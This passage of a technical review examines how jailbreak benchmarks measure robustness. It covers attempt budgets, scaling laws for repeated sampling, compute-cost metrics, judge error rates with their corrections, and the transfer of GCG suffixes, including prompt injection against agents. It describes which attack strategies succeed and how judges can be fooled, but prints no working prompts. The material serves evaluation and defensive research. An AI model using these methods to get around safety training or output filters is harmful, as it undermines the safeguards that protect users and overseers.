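Adaptive attacks also make it harder to compare models. If a skilled team spends a month on model A and a day on model B, A may look worse only because of the extra effort. A fixed list of attacks avoids that problem but may suit one model's weaknesses better than another's. The best compromise is probably to run the same list on every model, then spend the same amount of time and computation tuning attacks to each, and report both results. AI agents can now devise attacks too, so any fixed list is likely to go out of date quickly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando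 and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability by having agents try to break published defenses.

### Repeated attempts

Even for a single attack method, the score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes 63% over 100 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that did not account for the number of attempts each attack received. One attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and samples eight replies under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its tokens. A scoring model then selects the most promising of the 392 replies. The reported success rate on Llama 2 13B was 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, but GCG received only one reply per request. An attack with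 a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 replies under every setting. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts. The advantage came mainly from combining more varied replies with many attempts.

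Repeating a request can therefore be an effective attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier evaluation had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, also with about 50 attempts each. The best method scored 88% on this model, and most scored below 60%. The two evaluations used different judges, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, and 31% had succeeded on a single plain attempt. Even so, a jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should be compared with 50 plain attempts rather than one.

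In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 AdvBench requests, again on Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judging methods. They then sampled 100 replies per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally. The success rate rose to 100% when judged by string matching, 80% by a fine-tuned classifier and 50% by a language model. One of the researchers read through replies and estimated informally that about 42% of the requests had produced at least one real success.

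String matching does not check whether a reply makes sense, and some of the replies were incoherent. Repeated sampling makes such errors much more serious. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successes and its errors are independent, it will report a success for 63% of requests after 100 attempts, even if the model never complies. A judge accurate enough to score single replies may therefore be useless for scoring the best of 100. But the 50% and 42% figures suggest that many of the successes were real, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

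The budget can also change which attack looks strongest. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave a fictional-story template one reply per request and let a rewriting attack search from five starting points, with up to 25 replies in total. The template scored 32% and the rewriting attack 64%. When they allowed each attack at most five replies, the template rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also had only one starting point in this second comparison, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

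### Why real curves rise more slowly

The calculation with a 1% chance assumes that every behavior is equally difficult. Suppose instead that 10 of 100 behaviors have a 9.1% chance per attempt and the other 90 have a 0.1% chance. The average chance is still 1%, but the success rate per behavior grows much more slowly with more attempts.

| Attempts per behavior | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
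| All behaviors at 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 10 behaviors at 9.1%, 90 at 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 19% | 67% |

The easy behaviors succeed early, and further attempts on them add nothing. After that, progress depends on the hard ones.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real jailbreak data. They used results from Best-of-N, an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works, on 159 HarmBench prompts. For each prompt separately, success followed the independence formula closely. Averaged over prompts, it followed a power law for most of the models:

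−log(ASR after k attempts) ≈ a·k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and type of attack. When the ASR is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded. A small b means this share shrinks slowly. If b is 0.5, for example, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve it.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a power law appears when enough prompts are very resistant. More precisely, if p is a prompt's chance of success on one attempt, the density of prompts near p = 0 has to be proportional to p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B, the exception, supports this explanation. The attack eventually succeeded on every prompt, so no group of highly resistant prompts slowed the average down, and the model's curve rose faster than a power law.

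Testers can use the same idea to predict the effect of a large budget from a smaller test. They estimate how the chance of success varies across prompts, then calculate the effect of more attempts. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method's relative error in estimating b was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the curve.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law but not the importance of hard prompts. In Biroli's model, each prompt has a barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with a probability of roughly e^(−E). The barriers follow a bell curve, so that

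1 − ASR after N attempts ≈ the average of exp(−N·e^(−E)) over all prompts.

This distribution has fewer extremely resistant prompts than a power law requires, so the exponent b increases slowly with N. Someone who measured b over the first 100 attempts and assumed it stayed the same would underestimate the success rate at 10,000. Biroli fitted the full five-parameter version of the model to tests with up to 100 altered versions of each prompt, and it successfully predicted the results at 10,000. The tests covered only five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most used an attack that adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. The statistical model does not apply to GCG or PAIR, because their attempts are not independent.

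Robustness depends on the spread of the barriers as well as their average. In Biroli's fits, Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly lower average barrier than Gemma 2 9B (2.75 against 3.03) but a much wider spread (1.89 against 0.69). A model with a wider spread can take fewer attempts to jailbreak on easy requests and more on hard ones, so which of two models is more robust may depend on the number of attempts. Biroli set the noise level separately for each model, so these figures do not show which of the two is more robust overall.

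### Measuring cost in computation

One step of GCG can require far more computation than inserting a request into a template, but counting attempts gives the two equal weight. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) proposes measuring the attacker's budget in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. It estimates that running a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. The total covers the target model, the judge and any attacker model, plus the extra operations needed to calculate gradients.

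Each trial is an attack on one behavior with at most λ steps. For n trials, the risk is the share that succeed:

R(λ) = (1/n) Σ 1[trial i succeeds within λ steps]

The average computation per trial is

C(λ) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t c(t)

where c(t) is the cost of step t. The inner sum stops when the trial succeeds or reaches λ steps. Plotting R(λ) against C(λ) for increasing values of λ gives a risk-compute curve. A curve that rises steeply near the left edge means that the attack is cheap and effective. The main summary figure is the computation needed to reach 50% risk:

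C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

C@0.5 is infinite if the attack never reaches 50% success within the allowed steps. Higher values mean a more robust model. C@0.5 is an average over all trials, including failed ones, so the average per successful trial can be up to twice as high.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, on 200 HarmBench behaviors show how much the choice of attack affects the score. The compute figures are in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

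| Attack | C@0.5 | ASR within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 399.7 | 73% |
| PAIR | 38.9 | 97% |
| Templates | 22.8 | 94% |

PAIR has the highest success rate after ten steps, but templates reach 50% success at the lowest cost. GCG costs about 17 times as much as templates and succeeds less often. An attacker who only wanted to jailbreak this model would have no reason to use GCG, so its high cost does little to protect the model if templates work.

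The absolute compute figures are harder to trust than the comparison between attacks. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads around 2,000 tokens per verdict, so by the formula each verdict should take about 32 TFLOPs, more than the 22.8 TFLOPs reported in total for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues may have left out some of the judging or interpolated between budgets. Either way, GCG would use the most compute, because testing 128 candidate suffixes takes roughly 180 TFLOPs per step on a model of this size.

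The measure can also rank two models differently depending on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had received additional safety training. The extra training raised C@0.5 from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs under PAIR and from 21.2 to 24.5 under templates. But GCG reached a 50% success rate only against the safety-trained model, at 189.0 TFLOPs. Under PAIR, the ranking also depended on the budget. The ordinary model was more robust at small budgets, but after ten steps PAIR had succeeded 98% of the time against it and 75% against the safety-trained version.

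GCG ran for only ten steps, compared with 500 in JailbreakBench, so an infinite value may only mean that the attack needed more steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. Their measure also leaves out human work, which especially favors templates because somebody else has already written them. An attacker targeting a closed model may also care more about the price of each query, or the risk of losing the account, than about the number of operations.

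Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated their experiments with JailbreakBench's behaviors and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 on every measure (1 would mean an identical order). HarmBench and JailbreakBench can therefore produce very similar robustness rankings when the same team uses the same attacks, budgets and judge for both. This is further evidence that the choice of behaviors is not the main reason their published scores disagree.

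## How much does the score depend on the judge?

Two judges can score the same replies very differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates a harmful request into a less widely used language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back into English. Across three models, it succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to string matching, but only 2.7% according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. It ranked first of eight attacks on the first measure and last on the second. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies, and 31 were just the request translated back into English, which contains no refusal but is no use to an attacker.

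### Types of judge

String matching is the cheapest judge to run. It counts nonsense and off-topic replies as successes, and it misses some real successes because a model may apologize and then provide the harmful content anyway.

Developers train moderation classifiers to flag hateful, violent or otherwise prohibited text. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that producing harmful text is different from fulfilling a harmful request. A model can use toxic language without answering the question, or give dangerous instructions in neutral language.

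A classifier fine-tuned for jailbreaks, like HarmBench's, takes both the request and the reply as input. Mazeika and colleagues tested their classifier and several older judges on three kinds of reply: refusals followed by the harmful content, random harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request. Many of the older judges did poorly even on these simple cases.

JailbreakBench's judge is a general chat model prompted with written grading instructions. Researchers can easily change the instructions, but the model's safety training can make it refuse to grade. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B often refused, so they tested the 70B version instead.

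Other judges split the decision into parts. JADES, one of six judges in Mu's comparison, divides the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score each reply separately for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. A reply had to pass all three thresholds to count as a successful jailbreak.

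Researchers usually check automated judges against human labels, but human labelers also need a definition of success. Timm and colleagues told their labelers to look for specific, actionable guidance, while other researchers count any attempt to comply as a success. Labelers using the same definition still sometimes disagree. Chao and colleagues' three experts agreed on about 95% of cases.

### Attempts and useful answers

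HarmBench's judge accepts any clear attempt at the behavior, even an incompetent one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how much a jailbreak helps the attacker, which depends on the model's ability as well as its willingness. Their judge, StrongREJECT, gives each reply a score from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

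A language model sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. It also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores the average of its two rescaled ratings. For example, a reply with ratings of 4 and 2 scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A reply that does not refuse can still score 0 if both ratings are 1.

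An average StrongREJECT score differs from an attack success rate because an average of 0.4 could mean that 40% of the replies scored 1 and the rest scored 0, or that every reply scored 0.4. Nguyen and colleagues converted the scores into a rate by counting every reply above 0.5 as a success.

To check their judge, StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models under 17 attacks, and used the median rating for each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overestimated the human scores by an average of 0.48, StrongREJECT by 0.012 and HarmBench's judge by 0.013. The researchers also ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by each judge's scores. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for HarmBench's judge, but −0.39 for string matching, which tended to rank attacks higher when people rated them weaker. The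 two newer judges define success differently, but on these replies this made little difference to the average or the ranking.

String matching did so badly partly because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues showed this by trying 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that any change in its answers would reflect ability rather than willingness. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. An attack that lowers the quality of a model's answers can therefore score high with string matching and low with StrongREJECT.

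### What the error rates do to a score

Chao and colleagues tested six judges before choosing one for JailbreakBench. They collected 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, had three experts label them, and took the majority verdict as correct. They then added 100 examples from XS-Test, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

A judge's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Its false negative rate is the share of real successes that it misses, and its true positive rate (TPR) is the share that it catches. If the true attack success rate is p, the expected score is

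observed ASR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The first term covers successes that the judge labels correctly, and the second covers failures that it labels as successes. The last two columns below show the results of this formula for the measured error rates.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate | Score if the true ASR is 10% | Score if the true ASR is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
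| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 67% | 78% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 12% | 24% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 33% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 21% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 20% | 53% |

Even Llama 3 70B, the judge with the highest agreement, would turn a true success rate of 10% into a score of about 20%. In 100 replies, it would correctly label 9.45 of the 10 successes, but it would also label 10.44 of the 90 failures as successes. False positives matter most for robust models because nearly all of their replies are failures, so even a small error rate produces many false successes.

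When the true success rate is 10%, Llama Guard's score is the closest to correct, but only because its errors happen to cancel out. In 100 attempts, it would miss about six of the ten successes and add eight false ones. If the true rate were 50%, its score would be less than half that.

A judge can rank two models correctly and still understate the gap between them. If its error rates are the same for both models, the formula gives an observed gap equal to the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. This factor is 0.267 for string matching, so a true gap of 40 points would appear as about 11. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the factor is 0.829 and the same gap would appear as about 33.

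### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With Llama 3 70B's error rates as a judge, an observed attack success rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of (0.20 − 0.116) / (0.945 − 0.116), or about 10%. This correction can easily go wrong.

The correction is uncertain because the error rates are only estimates. The published percentages imply that 110 of the 300 test cases were real successes and 190 were not. Llama 3 70B made 22 false positives on those 190, so its true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. An observed rate of 20% would be corrected to about 14% with the lower FPR and 4% with the higher one. The correction also magnifies sampling error when it divides by a small number. For string matching, each point of error in the observed score becomes nearly four points in the corrected one.

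A more serious problem is that the judge's error rates depend on the mix of replies. JailbreakBench used the same judge to score the GCG attack against Llama 2 and got 3%, which the correction turns into an impossible −10%. PAIR scored 0% against Llama 2, but an FPR of 11.6% should have produced about 12 false successes in 100 replies even if the model never complied. The judge must have had a much lower false positive rate on Llama 2's replies than on the test set. Many of Llama 2's replies were probably plain refusals, which are easy to recognize.

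HarmBench's classifier may have looked worse than it is for a similar reason. Chao and colleagues report that many of its false positives were on the harmless XS-Test examples. Those examples made up over half of the failures in the test set, but a jailbreak benchmark normally contains only harmful requests. The 33% in the table therefore shows that the judge could affect a score, but it doesn't estimate how much the judge affected HarmBench's published results.

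A simpler correction multiplies the observed score by the judge's precision, the share of its claimed successes that are real. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends reporting the corrected score next to the observed one. The correction removes false positives but does not restore successes the judge missed. Precision also changes with the true success rate. Gao measured a precision of 83.5% for HarmBench's classifier on replies of which about 45% were harmful. The same error rates would turn a true rate of 10% into an observed 24%, and multiplying by 83.5% would lower it only to 20%.

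It is much safer to measure the judge's error rates on replies from the model and attack being scored. This takes more human labor, but researchers can then use either correction without assuming that the judge is equally accurate for every model and attack.

### One judge, several accuracy figures

Gao compared four judges on 596 replies that Mazeika and colleagues had collected to validate HarmBench's classifier. Three people had labeled each reply. Recall is the true positive rate. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

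| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of replies marked as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with instructions | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with instructions | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with instructions | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same replies would therefore produce an attack success rate of anywhere from 3% to 53%. HarmBench's classifier somewhat overcounted harmful replies, while the three chat models missed many of them. The chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so these results are weak evidence about prompted judges in general. In Chao and colleagues' test, by contrast, Llama 3 70B caught 94.5% of the successful attacks.

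Gao also found that changing how a harmful reply was presented, without removing the harmful content, often led the chat-model judges to mark it as safe. HarmBench's classifier resisted these changes much better, but it did not resist an attack that used its weights. An attacker might want to fool a judge to get past an output filter. A benchmark score could also be wrong without an attacker, if a model's usual style misleads the judge.

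Mu compared six judging methods on two other sets of human-labeled replies. The first has 400 replies from four models, and the second has 330 non-refusals from GPT-4o mini. For a fair comparison, Mu used the same language model for the five methods that needed one. On the first set, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JADES also had the lowest false positive rates on the two sets, 5.8% and 3.9%. Its developers had created the first set, which might have given it an advantage there, but it also came first on the second.

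JailbreakBench's instructions did less well in Mu's tests, although they ran on a different model from the Llama 3 70B that JailbreakBench uses. On the second set they reached 85.5% accuracy, but a judge that rejected everything would have reached 78%, because only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes. The published figures imply that the JailbreakBench method marked 85 replies as successes, of which 55 were real, and missed 18 other real successes. Its overall score of 26% was close to the correct 22% because the successes it missed offset some of the replies it wrongly marked as successes.

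*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest judge accuracy. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges they tested did only slightly better than guessing on average. Combining their scores did not solve the problem, because several judges often made the same mistake.

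Schwinn and colleagues labeled only replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had already marked as harmful, so these results do not mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. This selection removed the obvious refusals that other judges would have classified correctly, and left many harmless replies that one judge had already misclassified. HarmBench's classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test, 88% on Mu's first set, 78% in Chao and colleagues' test and roughly 50% in this one. Much of that spread probably comes from how the researchers chose the replies.

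The difficult replies still matter because an attack that makes thousands of attempts will probably produce a few. In one example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's score by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each behavior rather than stopping at the first.

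### Errors that differ between models

A judge can make two equally robust models look different even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, but the rate appears to be 46% for model A and 60% for model B.

These figures imply the following error rates:

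| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Expected score at a true ASR of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The judge is more likely to label model B's replies successful, whether or not they are. In this example, that creates a false gap between equally robust models, but the same error rates could also reverse a real ranking. If B's true rate were 30%, its expected score would be 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 48%. Model B would then look slightly worse than A, even though its true rate would be 20 points lower.

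A judge can make more errors on one model's replies than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an earlier report that two judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's typical safe replies as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. They recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model and attack, which researchers rarely do.

Timm and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 600 replies, covering part of their leaderboard. The judge had a false positive rate of 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0% for Grok 4.3, and it missed 24.7% of the real successes against Gemini and 23.0% of those against Grok. With rates this similar, judging errors would hardly affect a comparison between the two. But the 200 labeled replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no confirmed successes, so nobody could estimate how often the judge would miss one. The false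 positive rates for these two models were low, at 0% and 2%, but they don't measure missed successes.

On the leaderboard, a jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. If the judge misses 23% of successes and wrongly accepts 3% of failures, a jailbreak needs a true success rate of about 97% to have an expected score of 75%, so the real threshold may be much stricter than 75%. This assumes that the average error rates apply to every jailbreak, which is unlikely to be exactly true. For example, the judge missed 33% of successes for biology requests but only 11% for cyberattacks, so a comparison between subject areas would be less reliable than one between Gemini and Grok.

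The human labels may also have made the judge look slightly more accurate than it was. Timm and colleagues reviewed the 84 cases where the judge and the original labeler disagreed, without knowing either verdict, and changed 18 of the labels to match the judge's verdict. Nobody reviewed the cases where the two agreed, so any shared mistakes remained.

Researchers can also check whether human labels would change their conclusion. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, one person labeled 250 replies from four experimental conditions, including extra cases near the judge's threshold. The researchers weighted this sample to match the full data and estimated that human labels would change the conditions' success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points. The gap between two conditions could therefore shift by more than ten points, but none of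 the main rankings changed.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the choice of judge greatly changed the ranking of attacks but did not change the ranking of models. The averages over all eight attacks were as follows.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Model using StrongREJECT's instructions | 10% | 23% | 47% |

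Llama 2 was the most robust and Vicuna the least robust under every judge. Vicuna looked about twice as vulnerable as Llama 2 by string matching, but almost five times as vulnerable by StrongREJECT's criteria. When models from different families differ this much, an imperfect judge can still rank them correctly. Judging errors can much more easily hide or reverse smaller differences.

### Comparing models of different sizes

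A small model may stop refusing but produce nonsense, go off topic or give a poor answer. Different judges score these replies differently, so if they are more common in small models, the choice of judge can create or hide a trend with model size. As an invented example, suppose testers sort 100 replies from each of two models in the same family.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 40 | 65 |
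| Incoherent or irrelevant replies | 30 | 5 |
| Clear attempts with useless content | 20 | 5 |
| Useful harmful answers | 10 | 25 |
| **ASR by string matching** | **60%** | **35%** |
| **ASR counting clear attempts** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **ASR counting useful answers** | **10%** | **25%** |

The larger model looks more robust by string matching, equally robust if any clear attempt counts, and less robust if the answer has to be useful. All three scores describe the same replies correctly, but they measure different things. The middle row is the most relevant to whether safety training works equally well at both sizes, while the bottom row is more relevant to how much help an attacker could get.

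HarmBench's copyright scores rose in the largest models, a real example of this effect. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research indicating that the drop in answer quality after a jailbreak disappears as models become more capable. If so, the choice between counting attempts and counting useful answers matters most in comparisons that include weaker models.

Counting attempts does not fully solve the problem, because the judge still has to tell a bad attempt from nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges were slightly less accurate on replies from smaller models, but they tested only four models from three families, so the difference may have had causes other than size. With large models, the difficulty is that a detailed technical answer can look convincing and still be wrong. Souly and colleagues avoided this by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer well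 within an hour. Timm and colleagues used much more technical requests and did not check whether the answers were accurate.

Researchers who compare sizes should report refusals, attempts and useful answers separately, and check the judge by hand at each size. If most attacks fail, a judge with a false positive rate of 20% for the small model and 10% for the large one would create a gap of nearly ten points in measured attack success between two equally robust models. Detecting that difference in error rates reliably would take hand labels for about 200 failed replies from each model, rather than a few dozen.

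## Do adversarial suffixes optimized on one model work on others?

GCG needs a model's weights, so the GCG scores that researchers report for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude usually come from transfer attacks, which use suffixes optimized on an open model. This makes benchmark tables easy to misread, because two models can have similar scores without being equally robust. In the 2024 JailbreakBench results (Chao et al.), GCG succeeded on 3% of behaviors against Llama 2, using suffixes optimized with Llama 2's own gradients, and on 4% against GPT-4, using suffixes optimized on Vicuna.

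A transfer attack can fail because the target is robust or because the suffix works only on the model it was optimized on. The transfer success rate is therefore a lower bound on the target's vulnerability. For GPT-4 the bound was very loose, since random search succeeded on 78% of the same behaviors.

### Transfer and white-box scores on the same models

HarmBench allows a more direct comparison. In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG on open models in three ways. They optimized a separate suffix for each behavior on the target model, one suffix for many behaviors on the target model, and one suffix for many behaviors on four source models at once (Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B). The table gives success rates over the 400 text behaviors.

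| Target model | Plain request | Separate suffixes from the target | Shared suffix from the target | Shared suffix from the four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 24.3% | 65.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Orca 2 7B | 39.0% | 46.0% | 38.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.0% | 59.2% | 52.5% | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8% | 37.5% | 10.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | 33.0% | – | – | 42.5% |
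| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 21.0% | – | – | 22.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0% | – | – | 18.0% |
| Claude 2 | 2.0% | – | – | 2.7% |

The scores in the last column run from 60.8% on Vicuna 7B to 2.7% on Claude 2, but the Vicuna score is not really a transfer result, because Vicuna 7B was one of the source models. On several closed models, plain requests succeeded almost as often as requests with suffixes. The suffixes added one percentage point on GPT-4, less than one on Claude 2 and nothing on Gemini Pro. GCG therefore barely transferred to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in this test, although their scores of 22% and 18% alone might suggest moderate transfer.

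Comparing one model's white-box score with another's transfer score can also reverse their ranking. Qwen 7B looks much less robust than GPT-3.5 if its white-box score of 59.2% is set beside GPT-3.5's transfer score of 42.5%. With transferred suffixes, Qwen scored 38.3%, which makes it look slightly more robust than GPT-3.5. About 7 points of Qwen's 21-point drop came from using one suffix for many behaviors, and another 14 came from optimizing the suffix on other models.

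Transferred suffixes sometimes beat white-box suffixes, which are optimized on the target model. On Llama 2 70B, suffixes from the four smaller models did twice as well as shared suffixes from the 70B model itself, and on Orca 2 7B, transferred suffixes beat both white-box versions. GCG does not always find the best suffix, even with access to the model's weights, so a white-box score, like a transfer score, is only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, though usually a tighter one.

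### The 2023 claims and the first doubts

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced GCG and reported that its suffixes transferred surprisingly well. Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They optimized the suffixes on 25 harmful requests and tested them on 388 others.

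| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest success rates are for an attacker who tries several suffixes on each request. Elsewhere in the paper, Zou and colleagues report 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and credit these results to suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone. But in their table, the better Vicuna suffix succeeded only about 34% of the time on either model. PaLM 2's scores are also generous, because the researchers sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

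The choice of source models made a large difference to transfer. Claude 1 looked almost immune to the Vicuna suffixes, but the suffix made with Guanaco succeeded 37.6% of the time. Some of that increase could be chance, because only one such suffix was tested. Joining three suffixes into one string raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the request.

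Doubts followed within months. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that suffixes made on Vicuna 7B lost much of their success on other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, then ran a larger test on 13 open models. They repeated the original procedure with three sets of source models, made three suffixes from each set, and measured how much a suffix added to the plain requests:

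ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it)

Some suffixes transferred to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B, but the average change in attack success rate (ΔASR) was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained these three with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. Suffixes optimized directly on such models did not transfer consistently either. For example, they failed to transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in both directions.

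Meade and colleagues replicated some of the original results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that most GCG runs fail to produce a good suffix, and that a suffix optimized on one set of models fails on most others. They don't rule out that a suffix could work on many models.

The result within the Llama 2 family is weaker evidence than it looks, because a suffix that hardly works on its source model has little effect to transfer. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B had an average ΔASR of only 4 points on that same model, or one extra success in 25 requests. When the researchers optimized three suffixes on the 7B and 13B models together, two of them produced no harmful replies from either model.

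The test may also have missed some successes, because Meade and colleagues stopped replies after 64 tokens and judged them with Llama Guard, which had missed most real successes in JailbreakBench's tests. HarmBench's results for Llama 2 70B suggest that suffixes can transfer within this family. On the 200 standard behaviors, suffixes optimized on the four smaller models succeeded 15.2% of the time, while plain requests never succeeded. Those four included both Llama 2 models and Vicuna models, which are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2.

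The two groups also used different judges in their transfer tests. According to Meade and colleagues, Zou and colleagues used string matching, which tends to overcount successful attacks. The truth for models of that period is probably between the two groups' findings, with transfer frequent enough to be a real threat but too erratic for a single suffix to measure a model's robustness.

### Tests on newer models

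*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested transfer to much stronger models. It studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, so an attack succeeds if an AI agent carries out an instruction that the attacker planted in material the agent reads, for example by sending an unauthorized message. A program checks whether the agent took the action, so the results do not depend on a judge's interpretation of a reply.

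The researchers ran GCG on Qwen3 4B to find strings to place before and after the planted instruction. They optimized some strings for a single task and others, which they call universal, for 18 combinations of user task and planted instruction. They then chose 20 combinations for which the attack had worked on Qwen3 4B and tried the same strings on seven other models.

| Target model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
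|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

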